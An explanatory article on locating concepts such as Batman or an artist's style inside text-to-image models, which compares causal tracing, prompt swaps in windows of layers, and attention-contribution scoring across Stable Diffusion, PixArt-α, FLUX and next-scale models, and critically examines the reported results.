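# Locating concepts inside image generators, and separating the concept from its context

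## How image models use a prompt, and what locating a concept means

Text-to-image models are neural networks that generate a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Given the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert", a model generates a picture of a caped figure among dunes. In this literature, a concept is the piece of content under study, such as a character, an artist's style, an animal, a place or a brand. Everything else in the prompt and the picture is context. In this example, the concept is Batman, and the context is the desert, the walking, the light and the framing. Concept localisation is the attempt to find the parts of the network that the concept depends on.

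Researchers study where these networks store a concept such as Batman partly out of scientific interest, since nobody designed them to store it in any particular place. There are also practical reasons. Operators want to remove the copyrighted characters and unsafe imagery that generators reproduce, and users want to add things of their own, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. Both usually require changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, argue that changing only the parts that matter for the concept takes less computation and does less damage to everything else. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, found that an attacker who knows the location can plant a brand logo in a model's output with fewer poisoned training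 images.

### From words to picture

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, a network usually pretrained on another task, then turns each token into a vector. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "Batman" may already contain information about the words around it.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. An autoencoder learns to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. Generation begins with random noise in that grid. A second network removes a little of the noise, then repeats this on its own output for tens of steps or more. A decoder then expands the cleaned grid into pixels.

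Without the prompt, this process would produce some plausible image or other. The text steers it through attention. In the version known as cross-attention, each position in the image grid supplies a query, and each text token supplies a key and a value. All three are vectors, which the layer computes with learned matrices. A filing cabinet is a fair comparison: the query is the search term, the key is the label on a folder, and the value is what the folder contains. The layer compares every query with every key and hands each image position a blend of the values, weighted by how well the keys matched:

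Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q holds the queries, one row per image position. K and V hold the keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that sum to one.

In an invented example that ignores the other words in the prompt, an image position where the head will appear has match scores of 3 for "Batman", 1 for "desert" and 0 for "walking". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the position receives mostly the Batman value. Replacing "desert" with a word that scores 2 lowers the weight on "Batman" to about 0.71, even though its score is still 3. Because the weights always sum to 1, any measurement based on them also depends on the surrounding words. A token with a large weight can also have little effect if its value vector is very short, so some methods measure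 the size of the vector that the token adds, called its attention contribution.

### Three families of model

Most of the early evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion whose denoising network is a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the image grid through several resolutions and then enlarges it again. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes one such model with about 860 million parameters in the U-Net, 123 million in the text encoder, and cross-attention layers at several resolutions. The text encoders resemble the one in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Text vectors enter each cross-attention layer unchanged, so these layers are natural places to look for a concept. A researcher can give one layer different text without changing the text the others receive.

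Diffusion transformers replace the U-Net with a stack of similar blocks. The model cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes all the tokens through the stack. Each block contains attention, which lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. PixArt-α and SANA are diffusion transformers that keep cross-attention for the text. PixArt-α encodes the text with T5, a pretrained language model, while SANA uses a lightweight large language model. Zarei and colleagues count 28 blocks in PixArt-α and only 10 in SANA, so "a few blocks" is a larger share of SANA.

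FLUX is also a diffusion transformer, but it handles text differently. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that feeding the same fixed text into every layer is not ideal. Their model, Stable Diffusion 3, is not a U-Net like earlier Stable Diffusion models. It uses separate weights for text and image tokens but joins them into one sequence for attention, so each updates the other. *Seg4Diff* (2025) lists the four directions in which this joint attention can pass information: image to image, text to image, image to text, and text to text.

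FLUX.1 begins with 19 of these double-stream blocks, according to *ReFlex* (2025). *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), by the model's developers Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, describes the remaining steps. The model runs the joined sequence through 38 single-stream blocks, in which text and image share weights, then discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

Two things complicate the search for Batman inside the model. First, by the middle of the stack, the vector at the "Batman" token has absorbed information from the other words and from the half-formed picture. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) concludes that the successor model, FLUX.2, has no single layer where text and image meet. Second, *SHIFT* (2026) describes how FLUX.1 receives a pooled text embedding, one vector for the whole prompt, in addition to the vectors for the separate tokens. According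 to *DifFRACT* (2026), this pooled vector helps to set the scale, shift and gate values that adjust what each double-stream block does. Esser and colleagues note that a pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text. That might still be enough to hint at a famous character, and an experimenter who changes only the token vectors leaves the hint in place.

The third family does not use a denoising loop. *Infinity* (2024), a next-scale autoregressive model, builds the picture as a series of maps of growing resolution. For each scale, the transformer predicts the whole map at once from the coarser maps and the text, and the model enlarges the maps and adds them together. Flan-T5, a variant of T5, encodes the text, and the resulting embeddings reach every block through cross-attention. The model also projects these embeddings into the start token from which it predicts the first map.

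The same blocks run again at each scale, so the block alone does not identify a location. Jiang and colleagues, who generated images at 512 × 512 pixels over 10 scales, therefore specify a location by its layer, its scale, and its position in that scale's grid. They describe the early scales as fixing layout and viewpoint, and the later ones as adding the details that make a concept recognisable, such as a face.

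### Why one picture is not enough

The seed is an integer that fixes the random numbers used in generation. In a diffusion model, it determines the initial noise. Batman might fill the frame with one seed and be a small figure on a ridge with another. The attention values inside the model differ accordingly, so a ranking of blocks from a single picture partly reflects how that picture happened to turn out. Zarei and colleagues average their scores over seeds and over many prompts that name the same concept.

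How much seeds matter in practice depends on the model and the measure. Jiang and colleagues compared the top 5% of locations across 100 seeds and report an average overlap of 91.2% for Batman, where overlap is the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. This high agreement shows that the measurement repeats, but not that it measures the right thing. If every prompt puts Batman on a rooftop at night, the average over a thousand seeds will be very stable but will still mix Batman with rooftops and night.

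### What "located here" can mean

A claim that Batman is located in block 12 of PixArt-α could mean that the block carries information about Batman, that the appearance of Batman depends on the block, or that the block's weights store what Batman looks like. Papers often switch between these meanings, but each needs different evidence.

It is easiest to show that a layer contains information about a concept. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used an external classifier to label the results, for instance by gender. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from each layer's internal values. High accuracy means that the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract, but doesn't show whether later layers use it. Many values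 in a network may correlate with Batman only because they are computed after the point where the decision was made, so the researchers also changed the layers they had selected and looked at the resulting images.

Showing dependence requires such an intervention. Zarei and colleagues give selected blocks a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert", in which "a character" is a placeholder for Batman. All the other blocks still receive the concept prompt, which names him. If the figure loses its cowl and cape but the desert stays, the appearance of Batman depended on the text that the selected blocks received. Activation patching uses similar logic, but it copies internal values from one run of the model into another.

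The claim that a block stores a concept is the strongest of the three. A prompt swap cannot establish it, because the swap doesn't change the weights. The block might only pass information about "Batman" to a later part that turns the word into a costume. Some of the relevant knowledge may also be in the text encoder, outside the image network. Experiments that edit weights come closer to establishing storage. Zaleska and colleagues cite earlier work that removes or changes concepts by rewriting cross-attention weights directly, using a formula instead of further training. Even a successful removal is ambiguous, because the edit may have deleted the knowledge or only blocked access to it.

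The wording in this field tends to imply more than the tests show. Zarei and colleagues write about where knowledge "resides", but their central experiment shows where the model needs to receive the name. The result is useful, and it is localisation in the strict sense of finding the parts that a concept's appearance depends on, but it does not show that the costume is stored in those parts.

The word "where" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a place in the picture or a place in the model. Attention can also show which patches of the finished picture Batman occupies, and Zarei and colleagues credit *ConceptAttention* (2025) with showing that attention maps in models like FLUX do this well. Such a map can be perfectly accurate without indicating which blocks the figure depends on.

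The two kinds of location overlap in next-scale models, where one of the three coordinates is a position in an image grid. For concepts such as nudity, Jiang and colleagues found that their combined heatmap often traces a human outline. They argue that the method does more than find the body in the picture, because 94.7% of the targeted concept signal falls in the first two scales, before any fine layout exists, when each grid position covers a large part of the frame. This figure is slightly at odds with their account of late scales as the ones that make a concept recognisable. Perhaps the early scales determine the concept and the later ones add the identifying details, in which case a scale's share of the signal would not match its share of the visible detail.

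### Batman and the dark city

All of these methods face the difficulty that models learn a concept together with its usual context. For example, pictures and stories of Batman tend to include a dark city, so a model trained on them will associate the two. A dark city in the prompt may then suggest Batman even without his name, and the association may also work in the other direction.

Image models add details that the prompt doesn't specify. The prompt "a photo of flowers" doesn't mention a colour, but the model has to generate one. Zaleska and colleagues give the example of "USA President", which consistently produces one person, such as Donald Trump, though the prompt names no one. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a skyline at night could plausibly produce a particular cape.

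This can distort measurements in two ways. A researcher who ranks blocks by their activity on prompts like "the Batman on a rooftop above a dark city" may find blocks that respond to night scenes and attribute them to Batman. The researcher may also miss blocks that do matter. Suppose that selected blocks receive "a character on a rooftop above a dark city" instead, and the cape still appears. The researcher may conclude that these blocks do not matter for Batman, when the cape appeared because the rest of the prompt still suggested him. The same swap might have worked with a desert in place of the city. The measured location would then depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

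Jiang and colleagues call the problem context bias. The usual remedy is to pair each concept prompt with a neutral version and to vary the settings widely, so that the concept doesn't always appear in the same scene. Pairing keeps the scene constant within each comparison, but the scene can still suggest the concept, because the dark city is in both prompts. There may also be a limit to how well any dataset can separate a concept from its scene. Jiang and colleagues concede that highly correlated concepts may use overlapping pathways in a large model. If Batman and the dark city pass through some of the same blocks, a method that locates both there is correct.

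## Locating a concept by swapping activations or prompts between runs

Early attempts to locate a concept copied a layer's activations from one run of a model into another. Later ones mostly swap the prompt given to selected layers. The two methods can produce different results on the same model, because a layer may be able to restore a concept such as Batman to the image even if the model can generate him without it.

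### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Researchers first used causal tracing on language models, where they found evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store factual knowledge. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

The method uses three runs. In the clean run, the model draws "a house in the style of Van Gogh". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", the vectors that represent those words, and the style disappears. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that at every denoising step the researchers replace one layer's output with that layer's output from the clean run. If the style returns, that layer's output was enough to restore it despite the noisy embedding. Basu and colleagues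 call such a layer a causal state. They tested the U-Net's 70 layers one at a time, including attention layers, feed-forward layers and ResNet blocks, which are convolutional layers with a shortcut around them.

To measure the effect of a layer, they compared how well the restored and corrupted images match the caption c:

effect = |CLIPScore(restored image, c) − CLIPScore(corrupted image, c)|

The corrupted image is the same whichever layer they restore, so they ranked layers by the first score alone. To set the threshold for calling a layer causal, they had participants mark whether each restored image was faithful to its caption, using ten prompts per attribute. They kept the layers that worked for all ten prompts, averaged the CLIP score of each, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of captions. The line between causal and non-causal layers therefore depends on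 a small sample and on an automatic score that is less reliable for some attributes, such as style.

The researchers wrote the captions from templates. For objects, they placed 24 everyday objects in seven locations, as in "a photo of a dog in a forest", which gave 168 captions. They also combined 80 objects with seven artistic styles and with seven colours, which gave 560 captions for styles and 560 for colours, and wrote 56 captions about animals eating, running, sitting or sprinting. They dropped captions about viewpoint and the number of objects because Stable Diffusion often got them wrong even in the clean run. Pairing every object with every location gives modest protection against mistaking the context for the object, since no object appears in only one location.

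### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

Restoring layers throughout the U-Net could bring back an attribute, and more of the effective layers were in the half that enlarges the image grid than in the half that shrinks it. The effective layers differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style, but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions, and restoring a ResNet block in the shrinking half brought back objects. Basu and colleagues were surprised that the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, otherwise had little effect. They concluded that the U-Net's knowledge is distributed over many components.

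Some of this spread would appear even if the model turned the name into a style in only one place. Once the style is in the image grid, the outputs of many later layers will contain it, and copying any of them might restore it. A copied output is also a whole grid of values from the clean run, so it can contain the layout of the house and the colour of the sky along with the brushwork.

A stricter version of the experiment supports this reading. The researchers replaced the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In the examples they show, restoring one ResNet block still brought back the right object, while restoring randomly chosen non-causal layers did not. The later layers received no usable text, so information about the object must have reached them through the image activations. A causal state of this kind is a point from which the model can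 recover the picture, but the model may have turned the name into a representation of the object earlier.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only one location restored the attributes: the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the concept's name. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP encoder with 12 blocks, each containing a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each token in this encoder attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of "Van Gogh" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. To check the result, the researchers rewrote weights in that layer and successfully removed a concept. The same rewriting in other self-attention layers did not remove it.

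The location was the same for Van Gogh, dogs, the colour red and running, so the layer looks more like a point that all these words pass through than a store for any one of them.

### Where causal tracing stopped working

Whether the text encoder has a single causal location depends on the encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on other models. They found the single location in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, but not in SD-XL, a bigger successor, or in DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that encodes its prompts with T5. They concluded that a single causal state arises only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder and no other.

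The architectures suggest why. SD-XL has two CLIP-type encoders side by side, so restoring one layer in one of them probably leaves the other passing on a corrupted name. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder lets every token read the tokens on both sides of it, so information about "Van Gogh" spreads to other positions in the prompt, and restoring the last token of the name leaves those positions corrupted. Basu and colleagues give this second explanation for a related failure in DeepFloyd, where rewriting weights at the last token of a name did not produce sensible edits.

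The U-Nets also differed in how many causal states they had. These were dense in the Stable Diffusion versions but made up only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL, and DeepFloyd had no strong ones. DeepFloyd can draw a dog in a forest, so something in it must produce the dog. The experiment shows only that no single layer could bring the dog back.

### Swapping the prompt in a window of layers

The 2024 paper replaced restoration with LocoGen, a method that changes the text input of a few cross-attention layers.

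1. Write pairs of prompts, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
2. Choose m, the number of neighbouring cross-attention layers to change.
3. Generate an image in which those m layers receive the second prompt and all the others receive the first, starting from the same noise as the original image.
4. Compute the CLIP score between the new image and the first prompt, and average it over all the pairs. A low average suggests that the attribute has gone.
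5. Move the window along by one layer and repeat. The window with the lowest average is the location.

For facts, the procedure is reversed. The second prompt contains an updated answer, such as "Joe Biden" for "the President of the United States", and the best window is the one whose images most closely match that answer.

A model with M cross-attention layers has M − m + 1 windows of m neighbouring layers. SD-XL has 70 such layers, which gives 66 windows of five, compared with more than 12 million possible sets of five. Testing only neighbouring layers makes the search practical, but it cannot find a concept that depends on, say, layers 10 and 50 together.

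Basu and colleagues looked for the smallest window that worked. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they tried windows of one to nine layers for a Van Gogh prompt. A two-layer window removed most of the style, and larger windows hardly changed the CLIP score further. For the other models, they tried window sizes around the same proportion of layers. The table gives the layer at which the best window starts. OpenJourney is a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney.

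| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | varies with the prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president | 3 |

The paper gives different window sizes for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL in different places. Its appendix also numbers each layer's key and value matrices separately, so it is unclear exactly which layer "8" is.

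The paper infers from the match between OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 that locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But OpenJourney was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion's weights, so the match could also be left over from the original training. DeepFloyd has no common location for style, since Van Gogh and Monet depend on different layers. This makes it more interesting for anyone studying a single concept, because averaging over artists would hide both locations.

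The researchers also asked five people to rate 132 pairs of images, made with and without the swap, from 1 for no change to 5 for complete removal or replacement. They report that the swap worked in 92.58% of cases, but they count every rating above 1 as a success. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 86.67% of the total for facts, 62.22% for objects and 37.5% for style. In most of the style cases, raters still saw a fair amount of the original artist's style, such as Van Gogh's or Monet's.

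### When the model rewrites its own text

The same search works in diffusion transformers that keep cross-attention. Zarei and colleagues tried all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. They measured the effect on artistic styles with the CLIP score and with CSD, a score designed to compare styles. The best window lowered the CLIP score from 0.2255 to 0.2023 and the CSD score from 0.8481 to 0.7669. They then chose six blocks by measuring attention contributions, without trying any swaps. Swapping the prompt in those six lowered the scores to 0.2061 and 0.7781, about 85% of the effect for roughly a twenty-eighth of the computation. It therefore makes sense to find candidate blocks with a method that takes less computation and use the swap to check them.

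Removing some styles also took a larger share of the layers in PixArt-α than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Picasso's style took six to eight of PixArt-α's 28 blocks and Van Gogh's took about 12, whereas LocoGen used two of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two studies used different criteria for removal, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few layers are not always enough to remove a style.

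Joint attention rules out such a simple swap in FLUX. The text vectors that enter block 30 are the output of the 29 blocks before it, so vectors taken directly from the encoder would be unlike anything that block normally receives.

Zarei and colleagues solve this with two passes, one with the concept prompt and one with the neutral prompt. At a selected block in the concept pass, they replace the text input with the text input to the same block from the neutral pass. They leave the image tokens unchanged.

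This intervention is less clean than the same swap in PixArt-α. The image tokens may already contain parts of Batman from earlier blocks, and the text tokens in the selected block can attend to them. The text tokens copied from the neutral pass also contain information from that pass's image, which has a different character in the desert. The pooled text embedding may still contain some information about Batman.

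A swap in one block of FLUX changes the text in every later block unless the experimenter then restores the original text. Zarei and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they restored it. They found that swapping the text in just two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Those two blocks may be especially important, or the neutral text may have carried on through many blocks they had not selected.

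In next-scale models, Jiang and colleagues swap the text only at selected combinations of layer, scale and position. On 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate images, this reduced nudity detections in Infinity's output from 211 to 55. They describe the rest of the scene as fully intact, but the swap evidently removed more than nudity. On ordinary captions, it raised FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 29.32 to 52.42. The swap may also have missed some of the original prompt's influence, because the prompt can also enter through Infinity's start token.

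### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

If restoring one layer in causal tracing makes Batman reappear in the image, that layer is sufficient to produce him, given the rest of the model. If swapping the prompt in selected layers makes him disappear, the original text in those layers was necessary.

The difference between restoring activations and swapping prompts matters most when several blocks contribute to a concept. Suppose two blocks can each draw Batman's whole costume. Restoring either one brings Batman back, so causal tracing finds both. Swapping the prompt in just one changes nothing, because the other still draws the costume, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Now suppose one block draws the cowl and the other the cape, and Batman is recognisable only with both. Restoring one block is not enough, so causal tracing finds neither, but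 swapping the prompt in either block removes Batman.

DeepFloyd resembles the second case. No single layer in its U-Net could restore an attribute, yet changing the text in three neighbouring cross-attention layers could remove one. Similarly, in early Stable Diffusion, restoring a cross-attention layer did not bring back Van Gogh's style, but changing the text in two of these layers removed much of it. Both results are consistent with cross-attention layers bringing in the name and other layers turning it into a picture. They do not prove this, because the experiments also differ in method. Causal tracing copied the output of one layer, whereas LocoGen changed the input to several.

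LocoGen's fact experiments come closer to testing sufficiency. The selected layers receive "Joe Biden" while all the others still receive "the President of the United States", and the face changes. The text given to a few layers was enough to determine who appeared, at least among people who fit the description.

Researchers could test sufficiency more directly by reversing the usual swap, giving "the Batman walking through a desert" to the selected blocks and "a character walking through a desert" to the rest. If Batman appears in the reversed swap and disappears in the usual one, the text given to the selected blocks is both sufficient and necessary to produce him for that prompt. If he appears in both, the other blocks can also produce him from the text.

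### What the corruption removes

The results of both experiments also depend on how the researcher removes the concept from the prompt. Adding noise to the word "Batman" removes the costume, but also the information that the prompt is about a person. It also gives the model a vector unlike those it saw in training, so part of the response may be due to the unfamiliar input. In a CLIP text encoder, each word's representation depends on the words before it, so noise added to "Batman" before the encoder runs can also change the representations of "walking" and "desert".

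This varies with the word order in Basu and colleagues' captions. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the artist's name comes last, so the noise has no later words to damage. In "a photo of a dog in a forest", noise meant for the dog can also damage the forest, and in "a blue car", noise meant for the colour can damage the car. Their CLIP score compares the restored image with the whole caption, so repairing the forest raises a layer's score for restoring the dog.

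A matched placeholder disrupts the prompt less. "A character walking through a desert" is an ordinary sentence that the encoder can process normally, and it keeps the person, the walking and the desert. The swap then tests only for what distinguishes Batman from a generic character. It will not identify the blocks that put a figure in the frame, because both prompts describe one. This suits an operator who wants to remove Batman and keep people, but it is too narrow for finding everything the model uses to draw him.

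LocoGen's replacement prompts differ in how much they remove. "Robot" for R2-D2 and "fish" for Nemo are broader categories, like "a character" for Batman. Replacing "cat" with "dog" substitutes another specific concept, so it tests for what distinguishes cats from dogs and misses what they share, such as fur and four legs. For styles, the paper describes keeping the object in the replacement prompt, but its list of target prompts has only "A painting". If the selected layers received only those words, the swap removed the house from the prompt as well as Van Gogh.

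Neither paper compares noise with a placeholder on the same layers, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement comes from testing sufficiency versus necessity and how much comes from the type of corruption. An experimenter could separate the two by running causal tracing with "a character walking through a desert" as the corrupted prompt and restoring one layer at a time from the Batman run. The corrupted prompt would still include the desert, so any layer that brought back the cape would be restoring Batman to an intact scene.

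## Scoring where the concept's words contribute most

Researchers can find candidate blocks without prompt swaps by running the model normally and measuring how much the word "Batman" adds to the image in each block. They then try the swap only in the blocks where the word adds most. Zarei and colleagues did this for diffusion transformers, and Jiang and colleagues extended the method to next-scale models.

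### From attention weights to contributions

An attention layer usually contains several heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. Each head computes its own queries, keys and values, so one head might respond mainly to the subject of the prompt and another to its colours. The layer joins the results of all the heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection, which converts them into the format the rest of the network uses.

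Zarei and colleagues define the attention contribution of text token j to image token i as the length of a vector:

contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Wₕ ‖

Here aₕ(i, j) is the softmax weight that head h gives to text token j at image token i, vₕ(j) is that text token's value vector in the head, and Wₕ is the part of the output projection that applies to the head. Σₕ sums the vectors from all the heads, and the double bars give the length of the result. The formula combines how much attention a word receives with how much information it supplies.

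The table shows an invented example with two heads. The vectors have only two numbers each, and they already include the output projection.

| Token | Head 1: weight and vector | Head 2: weight and vector | Sum of weighted vectors | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Batman" | 0.2 × (6, 0) | 0.1 × (0, 9) | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.5 |
| "walking" | 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

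"Walking" receives more than four times as much attention as "Batman" but contributes a third less to the image. A researcher who looked only at attention weights would conclude that this block mostly handles the word "walking".

The formula adds the heads' vectors before taking the length, so they can cancel each other out. If the second head supplied (−1.2, 0) for "Batman" instead of (0, 0.9), the sum and the contribution would both be zero. That zero would correctly measure what the image position receives from the word, but it would wrongly suggest that the heads don't respond to the word.

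*ConceptAttention* provides some independent support for looking beyond the attention weights. It compares concepts with the output of the attention layers, and the resulting maps of where a concept appears in the picture are sharper than maps made from cross-attention weights. This result is about locating concepts within a picture, so it does not show that contributions are also better than weights for ranking blocks.

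### Ranking the blocks

To turn contributions into a location, Zarei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Write many prompts that name the concept in different settings, and generate images from them with several seeds.
2. In every block, compute the contribution of the concept's tokens to each image token.
3. Average over the image tokens, the prompts and the seeds, which gives one score per block.
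4. Rank the blocks by this score and take the top K.

They then swap the prompt in those K blocks to see whether the concept disappears.

Averaging over image tokens can rank blocks that add a little of the concept everywhere above blocks that add a lot in one place. Suppose one block contributes 10 to each of the 5% of patches that show Batman's cowl and nothing elsewhere, for an average of 0.5. A block that contributes 0.6 to every patch ranks higher, although the first block may do more to make Batman recognisable. This matters less for artistic styles, which usually affect the whole picture.

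Zarei and colleagues tested the method on six categories of concept and found that a concept's contribution is concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α. Part of this difference may be because SANA has fewer blocks, so each block's share would be larger even if the contribution were spread evenly.

Categories also differ in how widely their information is spread within a model. In FLUX, a swap in just two blocks, 3.5% of the total, is enough to lower the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, but information about animals is spread over many more blocks. This may be because a character's costume depends heavily on the name, whereas many parts of the model help to draw a giraffe. The placeholder could also matter. After a swap to "an animal", the model still has to draw some animal, and a savannah in the prompt might make it draw a giraffe anyway.

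Even concepts in one category can need different numbers of blocks. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four blocks was enough for about 80% of artists, though not for Picasso or Van Gogh. No single K suits every artist, because four blocks would leave much of Van Gogh's style in place, while using the 12 or so his style needs would swap the prompt in 43% of the model's blocks even for artists who need far fewer.

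These numbers depend on the quality of the ranking as well as on the model. If the fourth most important block for Van Gogh ranked twelfth, the researchers would have to swap 12 blocks to reach it, and his style would look more diffuse than it is. The ranking is imperfect, since its top six blocks in PixArt-α had less effect than the best window of six. To tell a diffuse style from a poor ranking, a researcher could restore the original prompt in the 12 blocks one at a time and check which ones the removal requires.

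### With or without the output projection

Zarei and colleagues later reported on their code page that omitting the output projection from the formula gives a stronger localisation signal, so the code can now use the length of the weighted value vectors alone.

This is a little surprising, because the projection is part of the layer. Without it, the score measures what the heads collect from the word, which may differ from what the image position receives. The projection could shrink a long value vector to almost nothing, and the shorter formula would still count the vector's full length.

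The version with the projection is also approximate. In FLUX, each double-stream block multiplies the attention output by a gate, a set of learned scaling factors, before adding it to the image tokens. The formula omits this step, so a block could score high even if its gate is near zero.

The note gives no figures and does not define "stronger". A stronger signal could mean that the top blocks stand out more clearly from the rest, or that swapping the prompt in them removes more of the concept. Only the second would show that the shorter formula finds better locations.

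### Adding scale and position

Jiang and colleagues call their method LoCo, short for "localizing concepts". It is a different method from LocoGen, the search over windows of layers. LoCo computes a score for every combination of layer ℓ, scale s and position p:

score(ℓ, s, p) = ‖ [ Σⱼ a₁(p, j) · v₁(j) ; … ; Σⱼ a_H(p, j) · v_H(j) ] ‖

The sums run over the tokens j in the concept's name, and H is the number of heads. The weights a and values v come from the cross-attention at that layer and scale. The semicolons join the vectors from the different heads end to end into one vector, and the formula takes its length.

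This score also leaves out the output projection, but it concatenates the heads' vectors instead of adding them, so the heads cannot cancel each other. For the vectors (1.2, 0) and (−1.2, 0) from the earlier example, the sum has length 0, while the concatenation has length about 1.7. A high score therefore shows that some heads are collecting information from the concept's name, even if the layer later cancels it out. Vectors for different tokens of a longer name can still cancel, because the formula adds them within each head.

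The researchers then average the score over the N prompts that name the concept:

L(ℓ, s, p) = (1/N) · Σᵢ scoreᵢ(ℓ, s, p)

L is the localisation map. They rank all its entries together and by default select the top 5%. The ranking keeps the positions in each scale separate, but for their heatmaps of layers and scales, they average over those positions. In InfinityStar, a next-scale model for video, a position is a point in space and time.

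Jiang and colleagues say that pairing the prompts suppresses noise from individual prompts, but neither formula includes the neutral prompts, which they use only afterwards, for the swap. The map therefore shows where the model uses the word "Batman", even for features that "a character" would also supply, such as a body with two legs. A layer whose value vectors are long for every word may also rank highly for every concept. The vector for "Batman" may contain information about the desert too, which the score would attribute to Batman.

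A simple correction would compute a second map from the neutral prompts, using the tokens of "a character", and subtract it from the first. This would give less weight to layers that respond to any subject, though imperfectly, because the placeholder can have a different number of tokens. Jiang and colleagues report that the locations selected for different concepts overlap by less than 5% on average, which is some evidence that such layers do not dominate the map.

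They acknowledge that they chose the 5% threshold empirically and that visually complex concepts may need more locations than simple ones, which would fit the results for Picasso and Van Gogh in PixArt-α. They suggest that future versions could set the threshold separately for each concept based on how sharply the map peaks, selecting fewer locations when a few values are very high and more when the map is flatter. However, this would rely on the score being a good measure of importance.

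### A model that does not seem to have scales

Jiang and colleagues describe Infinity, InfinityStar and HunyuanImage 3.0 as next-scale models, but HunyuanImage 3.0's developers describe it differently. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), by a team at Tencent, describes a large language model that predicts text one token at a time but generates images by diffusion. The team calls the overall framework autoregressive, which might explain the confusion.

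The autoencoder in HunyuanImage 3.0 shrinks the image by a factor of 16 in each direction. A 512 × 512 pixel image therefore becomes a single grid of 32 × 32, or 1,024, positions, and the model removes noise from the whole grid at once. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* does not describe a series of grids that grow from coarse to fine.

HunyuanImage 3.0 also has no separate cross-attention. It places the prompt and the image in one sequence, where image tokens attend to the prompt and to each other, and text tokens attend only to what comes before them. In ordinary text-to-image generation, the prompt comes before the image, so the vector for "Batman" does not absorb information from the picture as it does in FLUX. This makes the model convenient for measuring contributions, but LoCo's formula needs a small change because its softmax covers only text tokens, whereas the softmax in HunyuanImage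 3.0 covers both text and image tokens.

It is therefore unclear what Jiang and colleagues mean by a scale in this model. They may have treated the denoising steps as scales, but they do not say so. They report that swapping the text at the selected locations reduced nudity detections from 652 to 80, which suggests that the score identified useful locations. But this result is not evidence about coarse and fine scales if the model has none. That evidence has to come from Infinity and InfinityStar, which are closely related.

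### How much the first two scales can contain

The number of positions also matters for the claim that 94.7% of the concept signal falls in the first two scales. Jiang and colleagues do not say how they measured this percentage, but a rough count rules out one natural interpretation.

They do not list the grid sizes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also studied Infinity with 10 scales in *SACE*, and they give the first grid as 1 × 1 and the fourth as 6 × 6. If every grid is square and larger than the one before, the second can be at most 4 × 4, so the first two scales have at most 17 positions per layer. The fifth to tenth grids must have sides of at least 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which gives at least 559 positions in total. On these assumptions, the first two scales have at most 2.7% of all positions.

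The figure of 94.7% cannot be the share of selected locations that belong to the first two scales. The selected locations are the top 5%, and even if they included every position in the first two scales in every layer, those positions would make up only about 53% of the selection. If the second grid is 2 × 2, the maximum is about 16%.

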